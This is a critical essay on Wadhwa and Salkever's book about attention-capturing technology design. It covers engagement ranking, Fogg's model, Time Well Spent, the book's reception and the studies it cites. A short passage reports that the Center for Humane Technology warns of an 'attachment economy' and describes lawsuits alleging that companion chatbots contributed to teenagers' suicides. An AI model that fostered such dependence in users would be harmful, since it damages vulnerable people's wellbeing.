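# Vivek Wadhwa and Alex Salkever's "Your Happiness Was Hacked" (2018)

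## The book and its argument that technology takes away choice

*Your Happiness Was Hacked* is a popular book about smartphones, social media and e-mail by Vivek Wadhwa and Alex Salkever, two former technology executives. They argue that technology companies design products to hold people's attention for as long as possible, increasingly with the help of artificial intelligence, and that users lose control over their time and become less happy. Berrett-Koehler published it on 26 June 2018, with a foreword by the technology investor Roger McNamee.

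"Your Happiness Was Hacked" has nine chapters. The first catalogues the design techniques, and the short second chapter covers the origins of technology addiction. Chapters 3 to 6 cover love, work, play and life, with the most pages on work. Chapters 7 and 8 are about making technology healthier and more humane, and the ninth is a personal epilogue.

Both authors had helped build the industry they criticise. Wadhwa grew up programming, moved from India to the United States and became a senior technology executive at an investment bank. He then founded two software companies, took one of them public, and left business for academic research. Salkever started as a journalist, became an editor at *Businessweek* and then worked at several technology companies. One was Mozilla, which makes a web browser and, the authors admit, tries to maximise use much as other technology companies do.

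The introduction opens with a story from each of them. Salkever was driving on Highway 1 in Marin County, California, a winding road above the ocean, while his company's senior team traded messages about an upcoming announcement. He knew he could pull over, and a reply twenty minutes later would have done just as well, but he kept picking up the phone on the straight stretches. When he looked up from typing a reply, a group of cyclists was less than fifteen feet ahead. He braked in time. He thinks that if he had looked up two seconds later, he would have hit them and might have pushed them off the cliff.

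Wadhwa's story takes place on a family cruise to Cancún. His company was struggling in an economic downturn, the ship's computers were down, and he could think of little except his e-mail. He began to have chest pains, which grew worse as he climbed the pyramid at Chichén Itzá. On the flight home they turned into a shooting pain in his left arm. Even then he wanted to check his messages before seeing a doctor. His wife drove him straight to hospital, where doctors told him that another hour or two would have killed him. Wadhwa is sure that the stress of needing to be connected played a major part in the heart attack, but he and Salkever grant that nobody can measure technology's exact share of the blame. This caution is right, because a struggling company causes stress with or without e-mail. The story is better evidence of how strongly he felt the need to check his e-mail.

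### From income to unhappiness

The book's argument starts with the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time and attention and turn it into income, mostly through advertising. A minute on the screen is worth something to the company whatever the user gets out of it. Companies therefore measure engagement, meaning the minutes people spend and the clicks, likes and messages they produce. Wadhwa and Salkever point out that when these figures fall, or merely rise too slowly, someone's job is at risk.

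Designers under that pressure try to improve their metrics by exploiting familiar psychological weaknesses, such as the pull of an unpredictable reward or the tendency to leave settings alone. Each successful design makes users a little more likely to carry on without having decided to. Wadhwa and Salkever describe this as a gentle slope, on which people spend more of each day on their devices, their real choices narrow, and their sleep, work, family life and mood suffer.

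Wadhwa and Salkever care about conscious choice, meaning whether users decide deliberately what they do with a product and for how long. Smartphones may offer more choices than anyone has ever had, but in an article that India Currents reprinted, they call that abundance a mirage. A large streaming catalogue adds options, but it adds no conscious choice if the next episode starts before the viewer has decided anything. This standard is sensible but hard to apply from outside, because an observer who sees somebody watching a third episode cannot tell whether that person chose it.

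Some steps of the argument are also better supported than others. Few people dispute that companies track engagement and profit from it. For the last step, from lost choice to lost happiness, the preface relies heavily on correlation, pointing to loneliness and discontent that rose as smartphones and social media spread. The advertising motive also doesn't fit several of the book's examples, because those companies made their money in other ways. In 2018 Netflix made its money from subscriptions, Slack from fees paid by employers, and Apple mostly from selling devices. A weaker version of the argument still applies to Netflix and Slack, since customers who use a service heavily are less likely to cancel it, but it is harder to apply to Apple.

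### The techniques in chapter 1

Wadhwa and Salkever begin with menus, by which they mean any set of options that a screen presents. Somebody who searches Google for "Italian restaurant" sees a small box with a map and a few results, and is much more likely to click on those than on anything below. The iPhone had a control that wiped the identifier advertisers use to track people across apps, but Apple put it three layers deep, and Wadhwa and Salkever say few people used it. iPhone owners also couldn't change notification settings for all their apps at once. Wadhwa and Salkever find this odd in a company famous for simplicity, and it suggests that a bad menu may result from clumsy design rather than a plan to capture users.

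The technique Wadhwa and Salkever explain at most length is the intermittent variable reward, which comes unpredictably and so keeps people or animals repeating an action. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught rats in boxes to press a lever for food. The rats pressed only when they were hungry if every press produced food, but kept pressing if only some presses did. Wadhwa and Salkever write that casinos perfected this technique, and that slot machines now bring in 70 to 80 percent of casino profits. A modern video machine takes many small bets on each spin, which allows for what researchers call losses disguised as wins. If a player stakes a dollar across twenty lines and gets 40 cents back, the player has lost 60 cents, but the payout still feels like a win, and near misses have a similar effect.

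The book claims that a phone works in nearly the same way as a slot machine. Pulling down the screen to refresh an inbox is like pulling the lever, because it usually brings nothing much and sometimes brings something good. The comparison and its wording come from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. Wadhwa and Salkever concede that nobody explicitly designed smartphones as slot machines. The most alarming figure in the passage, that video gambling leads to addiction three to four times faster than betting on cards or sport, is about gambling for money and doesn't measure addiction to e-mail.

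Much of the reward is social approval. When a new user posts a first picture on Instagram, the app prompts their friends already on it to send some "love". On Snapchat, teenagers try to keep up "Snapstreaks", runs of consecutive days on which two friends message each other. LinkedIn sends its members weekly counts of how many people viewed their profiles. People keep checking because they don't know when the next like will arrive.

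With auto-play, the company sets the default, which applies unless the user changes it. Netflix introduced its version, Post-Play, in 2012. When one episode ends, the next begins, even if the viewer meant to go to bed. Wadhwa and Salkever would rather have viewers switch the feature on themselves, and they take the rarity of that arrangement as proof that companies know most people would decline. They admit that there were no public figures on how much extra viewing auto-play caused, and instead cite a survey of 37,000 consumers in which 37 percent of binge-watchers said they did some of their bingeing at work. By their own account, Netflix built Post-Play after noticing that some customers were already bingeing, so the feature catered to an existing habit.

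Wadhwa and Salkever's example for notifications is Slack, the workplace chat service. If a user left desktop alerts off, Slack displayed a warning that it "strongly" recommended turning them on. They connect such alerts with the fear of missing out, and cite research by Gloria Mark and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, in which workers checked e-mail an average of 77 times a day. Design explains only part of this behaviour. Almost every device and app has some kind of Do Not Disturb setting, and one reason they give for people not using it is that many bosses expect quick answers, which changing Slack's warning would not alter.

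*Your Happiness Was Hacked* also criticizes detours. Grocers put the milk at the back of the shop so that customers walk past everything else. Wadhwa and Salkever write that Facebook similarly sent people through the newsfeed before they could see the event they had come to look up, and that many got distracted on the way. They accept that looking at advertisements is part of the exchange for a free service, but they would have liked the option of paying for a direct route.

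All of this works better because people are bad at estimating time. You tap a red notification to see a photo you've been tagged in, and half an hour later you are still browsing other people's pictures. In a 2015 study the book cites, participants guessed that they spent about two and a half hours a day on their phones, but the true average was more than five. The study had only 23 participants, aged 18 to 33. Salkever had found something similar on a family holiday, when he wrote down every half hour what he had just been doing and found that less than a third of his time online went on work. The chapter's catalogue ends with the availability bias, people's habit of judging how common an event is by how easily they can think of examples. Wadhwa and Salkever argue that a feed full of distant crimes makes parents afraid of safe streets.

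### Fogg's behaviour model

Chapter 1 ends by tracing these methods mainly to B. J. Fogg, a behaviour scientist at Stanford University. Fogg ran a laboratory there for persuasive technology, meaning products designed to change what people do or think without forcing them. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that he had taught many people who by then worked at Facebook and Google. In one of his early experiments, people were willing to do more work for a computer that flattered them.

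Fogg set out his model in *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009). A person performs an action only when they have enough motivation, the ability to do it, and a trigger at the same time. Fogg later changed "trigger" to "prompt", as he explained in Publishers Weekly's *By Force of Habit* (2019), and his website, *Fogg Behavior Model*, now abbreviates the model to B=MAP. A prompt is anything that cues a person to act now, such as a ringing phone, an example he gave in a talk at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023).

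With the tagged photo, curiosity about the picture is the motivation, the ability comes from needing only one tap to open it, and the red bubble is the prompt. A company that wants more visits could try to work on any of the three, but motivation is the hardest to change. Fogg told Publishers Weekly that you cannot motivate people to do what they do not want to do. Sending another alert or removing a step is much easier. Auto-play removes the need for any action by starting the next episode automatically. Viewers then need motivation, ability and a prompt to stop watching, and at 11 p.m. they have no prompt.

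Fogg's model does not cover when rewards should arrive, however, so the slot-machine part of the chapter draws more on Skinner than on Fogg. A contributor to WNYC Studios' *A History of Persuasion* describes Silicon Valley designers' work as a commercial revival of Skinner's behaviourism, with Fogg among its best-known figures.

Fogg rejects the role. In an interview with Eva Kelley, *Meet DR. BJ FOGG*, he acknowledged that Mike Krieger, an Instagram co-founder, had taken his class and that Harris was also a former student, but he did not think that he "or any other scientist wrote the playbook" the companies followed. He also thinks successful persuasive products mostly help people do what they already want, even if that is wasting time, whereas Wadhwa and Salkever argue that the product overrides what the user intended. Both descriptions fit the viewer at 11 p.m., who wants another episode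 and also wants to sleep, so the disagreement is about which wish the product should serve.

### What the book claims about artificial intelligence

In the preface, Wadhwa and Salkever write that some of the world's smartest people use artificial intelligence to devise ever more effective ways of holding attention. In the introduction, they add that companies use it to steer people's movements and thoughts covertly, "outsmarting us and influencing us in subtle ways". Chapter 1 describes some of the data involved, such as Netflix's records of when viewers pause, rewind and give up, and the reading history that a news feed draws on. They hardly explain how companies use this data to steer people.

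The missing step is engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by a model's prediction of what each user will click on, watch or answer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by platform employees and academics, reports that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly this way. For every post it might show, the system estimates the probability that the user will click, like, comment and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and ranks the posts by their totals. Real systems often have hundreds more terms.

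To see what can go wrong, suppose the feed ranks posts only by expected viewing time, which is the chance that a user taps a post multiplied by the minutes they would then spend viewing it.

| Post | Chance of a tap | Minutes if tapped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acquaintance's wedding album | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |
| A message from a close friend | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

The system puts the album above the message. The user would have picked the message if asked, but the calculation doesn't include that preference. If the user then scrolls idly through the album for four minutes, the system records a success, which counts toward ranking the next album higher. Wadhwa and Salkever made the same complaint in India Currents, where they wrote that Facebook tunes its feed for clicks and taps without asking whether people enjoy the endless wedding pictures.

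The result depends on what the company decides to count. If it counted only the chance of a tap, the message would win by 90 to 30. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks dropped at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. By 2016 the site was using deep learning, the family of methods behind most modern AI, both to pick out candidate videos and to rank them, as Covington and Adams (2016) described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. A contemporary explanation, also titled *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), quotes the ranking model's goal as predicting expected watch time. So the technology the book alludes to was in use well before the book came out. It is also less mysterious than talk of outsmarting suggests, since the software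 makes predictions and sorts by them, and people at the company choose the goal.

Cunningham and colleagues collected experiments on how much attention ranking captures. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed closer to date order, and over three months those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. These are large effects for a change in the order of posts, but most of the scrolling continued without the usual ranking, so ranking cannot be the only thing that keeps people there.

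There is also evidence that what people engage with can differ from what they would choose on reflection. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to put together a feed for an imaginary person, they produced one that they found more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The researchers excluded the four volunteers who showed no such gap, so the study doesn't establish how common the gap is. *Compass* (2026) tested a video feed that takes account of what users say they want to see. In a small trial, its users got more of that material than a comparison group and spent a larger share of their viewing time on it.

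It also matters which actions a company counts. When Twitter released its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the fact that the code did not appear to predict whether users would pause over a post. Its reason was that ranking on pauses rewards things people cannot help staring at. The code that the company, now called X, published in January 2026 does predict pausing. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists pausing among 15 kinds of action, along with replies, reposts, blocks and reports.

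Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues were already surveying users about individual posts, so the complaint that companies never ask is no longer quite fair. The surveys included questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. But platforms can survey only a small fraction of users, so they have to use a model to predict everyone else's answers. At one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers.

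The book's view of the technology's commercial purpose has aged well. Meta (2025), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told investors that its AI recommendation systems had led to 5 percent more time on Facebook and 10 percent more on Threads in one quarter. The company attributed this to better and more relevant content, though we can't tell from the figures alone whether users would agree. Individual changes can have tiny effects. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) reports that the company's largest update yet to the ranking of its short videos raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent.

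### What the authors concede

Wadhwa and Salkever still say they love technology, and they do not ask anyone to give it up. They like Netflix, rely on e-mail and do not want to go back to paper maps. Wadhwa needs social networks to reach readers around the world, and he credits mobile phones with bringing financial services and cheaper health care to hundreds of millions of people in India. They worry about sounding like "grumpy quasi-Luddites", and they call themselves hypocrites for lecturing their children about habits they share. They also cite evidence that people who take an active part in social networks feel more connected.

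They also concede that effects differ from person to person. Their example is the fitness tracker, which relies on some of the same psychological rewards as a social feed. In a 2016 study at the University of Pittsburgh, 470 people went on a low-calorie diet, and after two years those with trackers had lost less weight than those without. Wadhwa and Salkever attribute this to people allowing themselves more food on days when the device showed more exercise. In another study, some people who used trackers with calorie counters reported better restraint in eating, while others reported worse symptoms of eating disorders. Wadhwa and Salkever conclude that no single approach to technology suits everybody, which is hard to reconcile with their preface, where they describe all of society as in the throes of "a massive, harmful addiction".

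## How the book was received, and how it compares with Time Well Spent

Much of chapter 1 comes from Tristan Harris, as Wadhwa and Salkever acknowledge. In 2013, as a product manager at Google, Harris sent ten colleagues a memo urging the company to respect users' attention. It spread to some 5,000 employees and led to a new post for him as design ethicist. In *'Our minds can be hijacked'*, a Guardian article about critics inside the industry, Lewis (2017) reports that Harris came to see the post as marginal.

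Harris, a former magician, made his case to the public in an essay, *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind* (2016). Magicians look for the limits of people's perception so they can influence an audience unnoticed, and Harris thinks product designers do the same, sometimes unintentionally. At least six of the ten techniques he lists reappear in the book: menus, the slot machine, the fear of missing out, social approval, auto-play and detours. Some of his examples reappear too, such as the milk at the back of the shop.

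### Harris's four questions about menus

Harris imagines a group of friends who are out on a Tuesday night and want to keep talking. They open Yelp, a review app, and start comparing photographs of cocktails at nearby bars. None of them notices the band playing in the park across the street. He suggests that people faced with a menu ask four questions:

1. What is not on the menu?
2. Why am I getting these options and not others?
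3. Do I know the goals of whoever provides the menu?
4. Does the menu serve my original need, or are the choices a distraction?

Asking the first question would have led the friends to the park, and asking the fourth would have reminded them that they wanted somewhere to talk. The third is harder to answer, because users can rarely find out what a company is trying to maximise. And few people will stop to ask four questions every time they open an app.

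Wadhwa and Salkever pass the questions on to their readers and promise that the internet will never look the same again. Harris himself expects more from the industry. For eight of the ten techniques he describes, he suggests something that companies or an independent body could do. Phones could hold back messages until times the user has picked, for instance, and an "FDA for tech", named after the US food and drug regulator, could watch for abuses. He also wants someone to label choices by how much effort they take. His example is the *New York Times*, where readers who clicked to cancel a digital subscription got an e-mail telling them to phone a number open only at certain times.

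The book also has proposals for companies and governments, and it repeats Harris's call for a digital bill of rights, but it gives more space to personal habits and work. Wadhwa and Salkever add six questions of their own, such as whether a technology makes people happier or hurts those around them. These questions are about the user's life rather than the menu of choices a technology offers.

### From Time Well Spent to the Center for Humane Technology

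Harris and James Williams, who had built the metrics system for Google's search advertising, founded Time Well Spent, a campaign to judge products by whether users value the time they spend on them. Williams worried more about politics than about wasted time. He told Lewis that companies competing for attention favour people's impulses over their intentions, which rewards outrage and helps politicians who are good at provoking it. He saw this in Donald Trump's campaign and the Brexit referendum, but also in the unexpected popularity of Bernie Sanders and Jeremy Corbyn, and an explanation that covers such different results is hard to test.

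In January 2018, the activist investor JANA Partners and the California State Teachers' Retirement System joined the critics. They wrote to Apple's board asking for more ways for parents to limit children's iPhone use. They argued, as quoted in Axios' *The growing war on tech addiction*, that it would "defy common sense" to think heavy use had no effect on developing brains. This argument relies on plausibility rather than evidence. Still, Apple was a sensible company to ask, because a business that sells devices can help people use them less without losing much income.

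The Center for Humane Technology, the successor to Time Well Spent, opened on 4 February. Its members came from Google, Facebook and Mozilla, where Salkever had worked. Quartz reported that they would lobby for a bill to fund research into technology's effects on children's health. The Center and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced a campaign called Truth About Tech. According to mindbodygreen's *Why Ex-Silicon Valley Execs Are Rebelling Against Technology* (2018), the campaign would include tips for individuals on using technology more mindfully. But the Center's main target was the industry, and the Center warned on its website that technology was hijacking "our minds and society".

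Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor and mentor to Mark Zuckerberg who helped launch the Center, wrote the book's foreword. In it he calls Harris "my partner" and says that Wadhwa and Salkever distilled the work of Harris, Williams and others, so his praise is not an independent endorsement. In *Is Facebook causing the end of happiness?* (2018), Wadhwa wrote that he and Salkever had started on the book more than a year before, and that McNamee's campaign did not surprise him.

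The allies disagree about whether the platforms addict people on purpose. McNamee writes that they "consciously addict their users". Harris told Lewis that companies never set out to make their products addictive, but tried things under pressure from advertising and sometimes hit on an effective design by accident. A friend at Facebook had told him that the notification icon was going to be blue, to match the site. Nobody used it, so the designers made it red, and then everyone did. Harris's version is more plausible, since a company that keeps whatever raises its numbers can end up with a compulsive product without anyone planning one. It also fits better with Wadhwa and Salkever's admission that nobody designed phones as slot machines.

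### The Center's move to AI chatbots

Wadhwa and Salkever expected virtual reality to be the next highly addictive technology, but the Center now worries more about chatbots. In *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), it warns of a business that exploits people's capacity to form bonds, as social media exploited their attention. The argument comes from the researcher Zak Stein, whose views the Center summarizes in *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*. He says the capture of attention is like substance abuse, while attachment to a chatbot is like a bad relationship. Taking the chatbot away is not enough, he says, because the user will grieve for it. He is most concerned about people who never become ill enough for a diagnosis but come to prefer confiding in a machine. One of his remedies is to make chatbots deliberately boring, so that they are never more engaging than real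 people.

The Center has also been an expert consultant to the lawyers in two lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, as the Center's *Litigation Case Study: Character.AI and Google* reports. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They argue that ChatGPT's design was defective, according to the Center's *Litigation Case Study: OpenAI*.

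This is the same complaint about design that Harris made in 2016, applied to a product that can hold a conversation. The evidence is still thin. A court's refusal to dismiss a claim only lets it proceed, and the Center's accounts of the cases come from an adviser to one side. Stein has studied dozens of cases, enough to take the problem seriously but not to show how common it is among hundreds of millions of users.

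### What the reviewers said

*Your Happiness Was Hacked* got few reviews, and none of the critics checked the studies it cites. Its publisher's page at Penguin Random House includes endorsements from, among others, the Harvard economist Richard Freeman and Sophie Vandebroek, a research executive at IBM, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books. The page also quotes one review, in Foreword Reviews, where Barry Silverstein called the book "incisive" and "timely" and liked its practical advice. The publisher had supplied free copies but paid no fee. The magazine says it recommends only books it loves, so its praise is less informative than praise elsewhere. Abhijit Bhaduri, who writes about careers and leadership, also reviewed the book favourably on his blog, and thought its simple ways of regaining control were worth more than its warnings.

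G. Raghuram, director of the Indian Institute of Management in Bangalore, had more doubts. In *The Dark Side* (2018), his review for Business Today, he accepts that the arguments have merit but asks whether people have always had such worries. Many feared that calculators would destroy numerical skill. He suggests that early readers of printed books must have looked as if their happiness had been hacked, and that television had couch potatoes long before Netflix.

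Wadhwa and Salkever address a similar comparison in chapter 1. They grant that soft-drink makers, tobacco companies and fast-food chains also try to build habits, but reply that nobody spends nine hours a day eating at McDonald's or panics about a misplaced soda. They add that even a heavy smoker can go an hour or two without a cigarette, while ordinary people rarely get through two hours of a working day without going online. The last comparison is weak because many people have to be online to do their jobs. A better reply to Raghuram is that a company can keep adjusting a feed to hold each reader for longer, which it can't do with a printed book. His examples do show that early alarm doesn't reliably predict lasting harm.

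Vikram Johri wrote the most critical review, *The fault lies not in our tech*, for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. He says Wadhwa and Salkever take their premise too far. He agrees that the heart attack and the near miss with the cyclists show how harmful a compulsion can be, but he does not think they reveal a fault in technology. He writes that blaming technology when people misjudge the time and place to use it is like blaming the telephone for bad news. He finds the book stronger on dating apps, though he thinks Tinder only accentuates an existing wish for sex without emotional ties. He also thinks people answer e-mail at all hours at least as much because of career pressure as because of a flickering icon.

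Johri also notes that Wadhwa and Salkever concede the harms vary from person to person. He reasons that the ability to disconnect must therefore depend on factors such as family, friendships and hobbies, and that a middle manager who plays a lot of tennis may find it easier than one who lives for work. He is probably right, but this doesn't absolve the designers, just as slot machines still take money from people who can't walk past them even though plenty of others can.

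His objection works best against the two opening stories, which are about work messages and don't involve a feed that a company had tuned to hold attention. Harris similarly says that e-mail became a slot machine by accident, since no one profits when millions of people check it and find nothing. An unnamed reviewer, reprinted in India Currents, complains that the book treats fairly harmless e-mail like apps built to hook people. Wadhwa and Salkever would have made a stronger case if they had separated e-mail from those apps.

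The India Currents reviewer "highly recommended" the book but wanted it to be tougher. Wadhwa's newspaper columns were blunt, but here he and Salkever are so careful to present both sides that they often fail to take a stand, and their proposed fixes are weak. Johri thinks their solution is too drastic, but he overstates their position when he says they see switching off as the only way to stay sane.

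### The missing politics

Johri also complains that the book neglects what he considers the real threat, the use of technology for sectarian or totalitarian purposes. He wanted it to discuss why disinformation spreads and how governments use citizens' data, including through Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system.

McNamee's foreword mentions Russian interference in the 2016 American election, the Brexit vote, the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and Facebook advertising tools that allowed illegal discrimination in housing. Wadhwa raised similar concerns in a 2018 interview with Chidanand Rajghatta. He called WhatsApp a threat to democracy in India because its groups had become the most effective way to spread misinformation and hatred. He also said he had never imagined that social media would so quickly facilitate genocide in Myanmar and the rise of demagogues in the United States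 and Europe.

The people behind the book had therefore thought about the subject, but a few paragraphs in a foreword and an interview given elsewhere are not the long discussion that Johri found missing. That discussion would also have needed a somewhat different argument, because WhatsApp at the time had no advertisements and no ranked feed. Rumours spread there because people could forward them to whole groups at once, so the problem was less how long users stayed than how far a message could travel. After a series of lynchings that followed false messages, the Indian government pressured the company, and WhatsApp said it would restrict forwarding, evidently accepting that its design had contributed to the problem.

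### Nir Eyal's case for managing distraction yourself

Nir Eyal, another former student of B. J. Fogg, taught companies how to make products habit-forming. In his book *Hooked*, he wrote that designers intended people to feel an urge to check Facebook or YouTube and to still be scrolling an hour later. He therefore attributes more deliberate planning to the industry than Harris does, but he finds it much less troubling.

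Lewis describes Eyal's speech at his 2017 Habit Summit, where designers and entrepreneurs had paid up to $1,700 to learn these methods. Eyal warned them not to let persuasion become coercion, but he dismissed comparisons with drugs. He said that we do not blame a baker for making delicious treats, and should not blame technology companies for making products we want to use. He told the audience "We are in control" and explained how he protected himself. A browser extension removed the YouTube prompts that might draw him in, and a timer on a power outlet cut off his family's internet at a set time every day.

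The method applies Fogg's model in reverse. Pew Research Center's *Intervention ideas to ease problems* (2018) summarises Eyal's position that people can use motivation, triggers and ability to break a habit as well as to form one. The extension removes a trigger, and the timer removes the ability to go online. A family can start using either immediately, without waiting for a new law or for Facebook to change its approach.

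Wadhwa and Salkever would probably answer with their argument about defaults. They argue that Slack still makes interruption the default, because users must switch on Do Not Disturb to avoid it. Facebook's auto-play control also took several steps to find. They admit that making auto-play opt-in may sound paternalistic, but argue that a pause lets viewers decide whether to continue before they have learned to expect the next episode.

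Eyal's comparison with a baker is also flawed because a baker earns nothing extra if a customer lingers over a cake, whereas a company funded by advertising earns more from every additional minute. But Eyal is right that people want these products partly because they are good, and some viewers are glad when the next episode starts. His own precautions show that a determined person can regain control, but also that an expert on habits did not trust willpower alone.

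In his 2018 article, Wadhwa advises readers to turn off most alerts and check e-mail in batches, but he also wants phone makers to offer a "focus mode" and YouTube to ask new users whether they want auto-play. McNamee goes further. Pew Research Center quotes him as saying that companies should give up advertising, because otherwise they will still have a financial reason to create addiction.

### Two disagreements

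One dispute is about whether design causes the harm. Johri thinks technology mostly amplifies pressures from work and the way people live, while Harris, Wadhwa and Salkever think design does damage of its own. Eyal is closer to them than his speech suggests, because he agrees that design creates habits and denies only that it leaves people powerless. Researchers can test part of this by changing a product for some of its users and comparing how the two groups behave and feel.

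The other dispute is about who should act. Eyal starts with the user, Harris with shared design standards and McNamee with the business model, while Wadhwa and Salkever ask something of everyone. Settling the first dispute would not settle this one, because someone could accept that auto-play keeps people up late and still say that viewers should switch it off themselves. The argument for making the company switch it off by default is that the change would also apply to people who would never look for the setting.

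## Does the evidence show lost control and lost happiness?

Wadhwa and Salkever claim that people use technology more than they want to, that this makes them less happy, and that design is the cause. Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone can watch more television than they meant to without becoming less happy. And someone whose phone makes them miserable may be checking it because of a demanding boss, which was Johri's objection to the book.

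### Trends that rise together

Wadhwa and Salkever's preface relies on correlation for its claim about lost happiness. They went further in *How the Promise of Technology Has Mutated Into Addiction and Despair*, an essay for the bookseller Porchlight Books, where they wrote that suicide had risen markedly in every American state over 30 years and that the pattern matched the arrival of the internet almost exactly. The pattern doesn't match, because the national suicide rate fell from 1986 to 1999, while millions of Americans were going online for the first time, and rose only after that, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

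A better match in time would not have proved much either, because any two things that grow over the same decade will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Comparing individuals is an improvement, but lonely people may use their phones more, and a third factor such as poverty may affect both mood and phone use. The psychologist Jean Twenge, who blames screens for teenagers' unhappiness, conceded to Medical Xpress (2018) that her own study "can't show causation", though she said other studies had found that social media use came before the unhappiness. The happiest teenagers in her data used digital media for a little under an hour a day, rather than not at all.

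These correlations are even weaker evidence about design. If employers forced everyone to answer messages at midnight on a plain e-mail program, use and unhappiness would still rise together. The preface has a similar problem when it blames smartphone addiction for an epidemic of distracted driving. It cites nearly 3,500 deaths in 2015, but that total includes deaths involving any distraction, including food and passengers.

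### Three studies the book relies on

Wadhwa and Salkever's publisher advertises the audiobook by asking whether readers sympathise with students who "endured painful shocks rather than be separated from their phones". No experiment offered students that choice. In *Just think* (2014), the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to put away all their belongings, including phones and pens, then sit alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In one of the 11 studies, participants could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock. Among the 42 people who had earlier said they would pay to avoid another shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man gave himself 190 shocks, and the researchers left him out of their averages.

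The preface is closer to the original, saying that people chose shocks over being left alone with their thoughts "and without any technologies". But the participants had no books or pens either. In another of the studies, with participants recruited at a farmers' market and a church, Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that frequent users of smartphones or social media enjoyed thinking less than other people did.

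It is also unclear whether the participants were desperate. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reexamined the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and pointed out that 57 percent never pressed the button. Of the 18 who did, 14 gave curiosity as a reason and four mentioned boredom. On average, participants had rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy their thoughts and were surprised by the data. In later experiments, reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, between 63 and 89 percent of participants shocked themselves, so the behaviour is real. But prompting people to think unpleasant thoughts had no significant effect on how often they did it, which suggests that escaping their thoughts was not the main reason. The study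 supports a claim about boredom and curiosity and has very little to do with phones.

The fitness-tracker trial was much more rigorous. John Jakicic and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh randomly assigned about 470 overweight young adults to two versions of a weight-loss programme. According to the official NHLBI summary, *Innovative Approaches for Diet, Exercise, and Activity (IDEA)*, both groups got the same diet, exercise targets and group sessions for the first six months. After that, both also got text messages and phone calls. One group then recorded its exercise on a website, while the other wore a tracking device on the upper arm. After two years, the group with trackers had lost an average of 3.5 kilograms, compared with 5.9 kilograms for the group without them.

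So the trackers did not help, and they may have done harm. But the book's explanation, that users ate more on active days, was a guess. Jakicic told Science News' *Activity trackers fall short in weight-loss trial* "We've been scratching our heads" about the result. He told MPR News' *Weight loss on your wrist?* (2016) that people who had exercised a lot "might eat more", and suggested that missing a daily target might also discourage some of them. The trial could not test what people ate on high-exercise days, because it measured diet every six months with a questionnaire about the previous month. The University of Pittsburgh's *Activity Trackers Are Ineffective at Sustaining Weight Loss* (2016) reports no significant difference between the groups in diet or activity.

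The guess could still be right. By the usual rule of thumb, a kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700 kilocalories, so a gap of 2.4 kilograms over 18 months works out to roughly 34 kilocalories a day, about half a biscuit. A questionnaire about last month's meals would easily miss a difference that small.

The book's claim that people badly underestimate their phone time comes from *Beyond Self-Report* (Andrews, Ellis and colleagues, 2015), which used an app to track the Android phones of staff and students at the University of Lincoln for two weeks. The 23 participants guessed 4.1 hours a day on average, not the two and a half given in the book. The app recorded an average of 5.05 hours, and in a sample this small the difference could be due to chance. The recorded figure may also be too high, because the app counted music playing with the screen off and sometimes counted a phone that was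 switched off.

People did, however, badly underestimate how often they picked up the phone. They guessed 37 times a day, and the app recorded 85. More than half of these uses lasted under 30 seconds. This is good evidence for the book's claim that people check their phones without thinking, but not for its claim that they lose hours to them.

Andrews and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about problem use, meaning use that is hard to limit and that harms sleep, work, relationships or mood. Scores were not significantly correlated with hours of use or number of pickups, so the researchers concluded that heavy users are not necessarily problem users. That conclusion is sensible, but their data can't establish it because the sample was too small. The correlation with hours was 0.30, and with only 23 people it had to exceed about 0.41 to be significant.

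### Block's four signs and the word "addiction"

For a definition of addiction, the book turns to a 2008 article by the psychiatrist Jerald Block. Wadhwa published the passage as an extract. Block looked for four signs:

1. Excessive use, often with a lost sense of time or neglect of basic needs such as food and sleep.
2. Withdrawal, such as anger, tension or depression when the person cannot get online.
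3. Tolerance, meaning a need for better equipment, more software or more hours.
4. Harmful consequences, including arguments, lying, isolation, fatigue and poor achievement.

The signs are useful for describing a severe case, but they are easy to read into behavior that has another cause. Wadhwa's distress on his cruise looks like withdrawal, but his company's troubles could explain it just as well. Block had gaming, sexual preoccupation and messaging in mind, and Wadhwa and Salkever extend the signs to social media, shopping and video.

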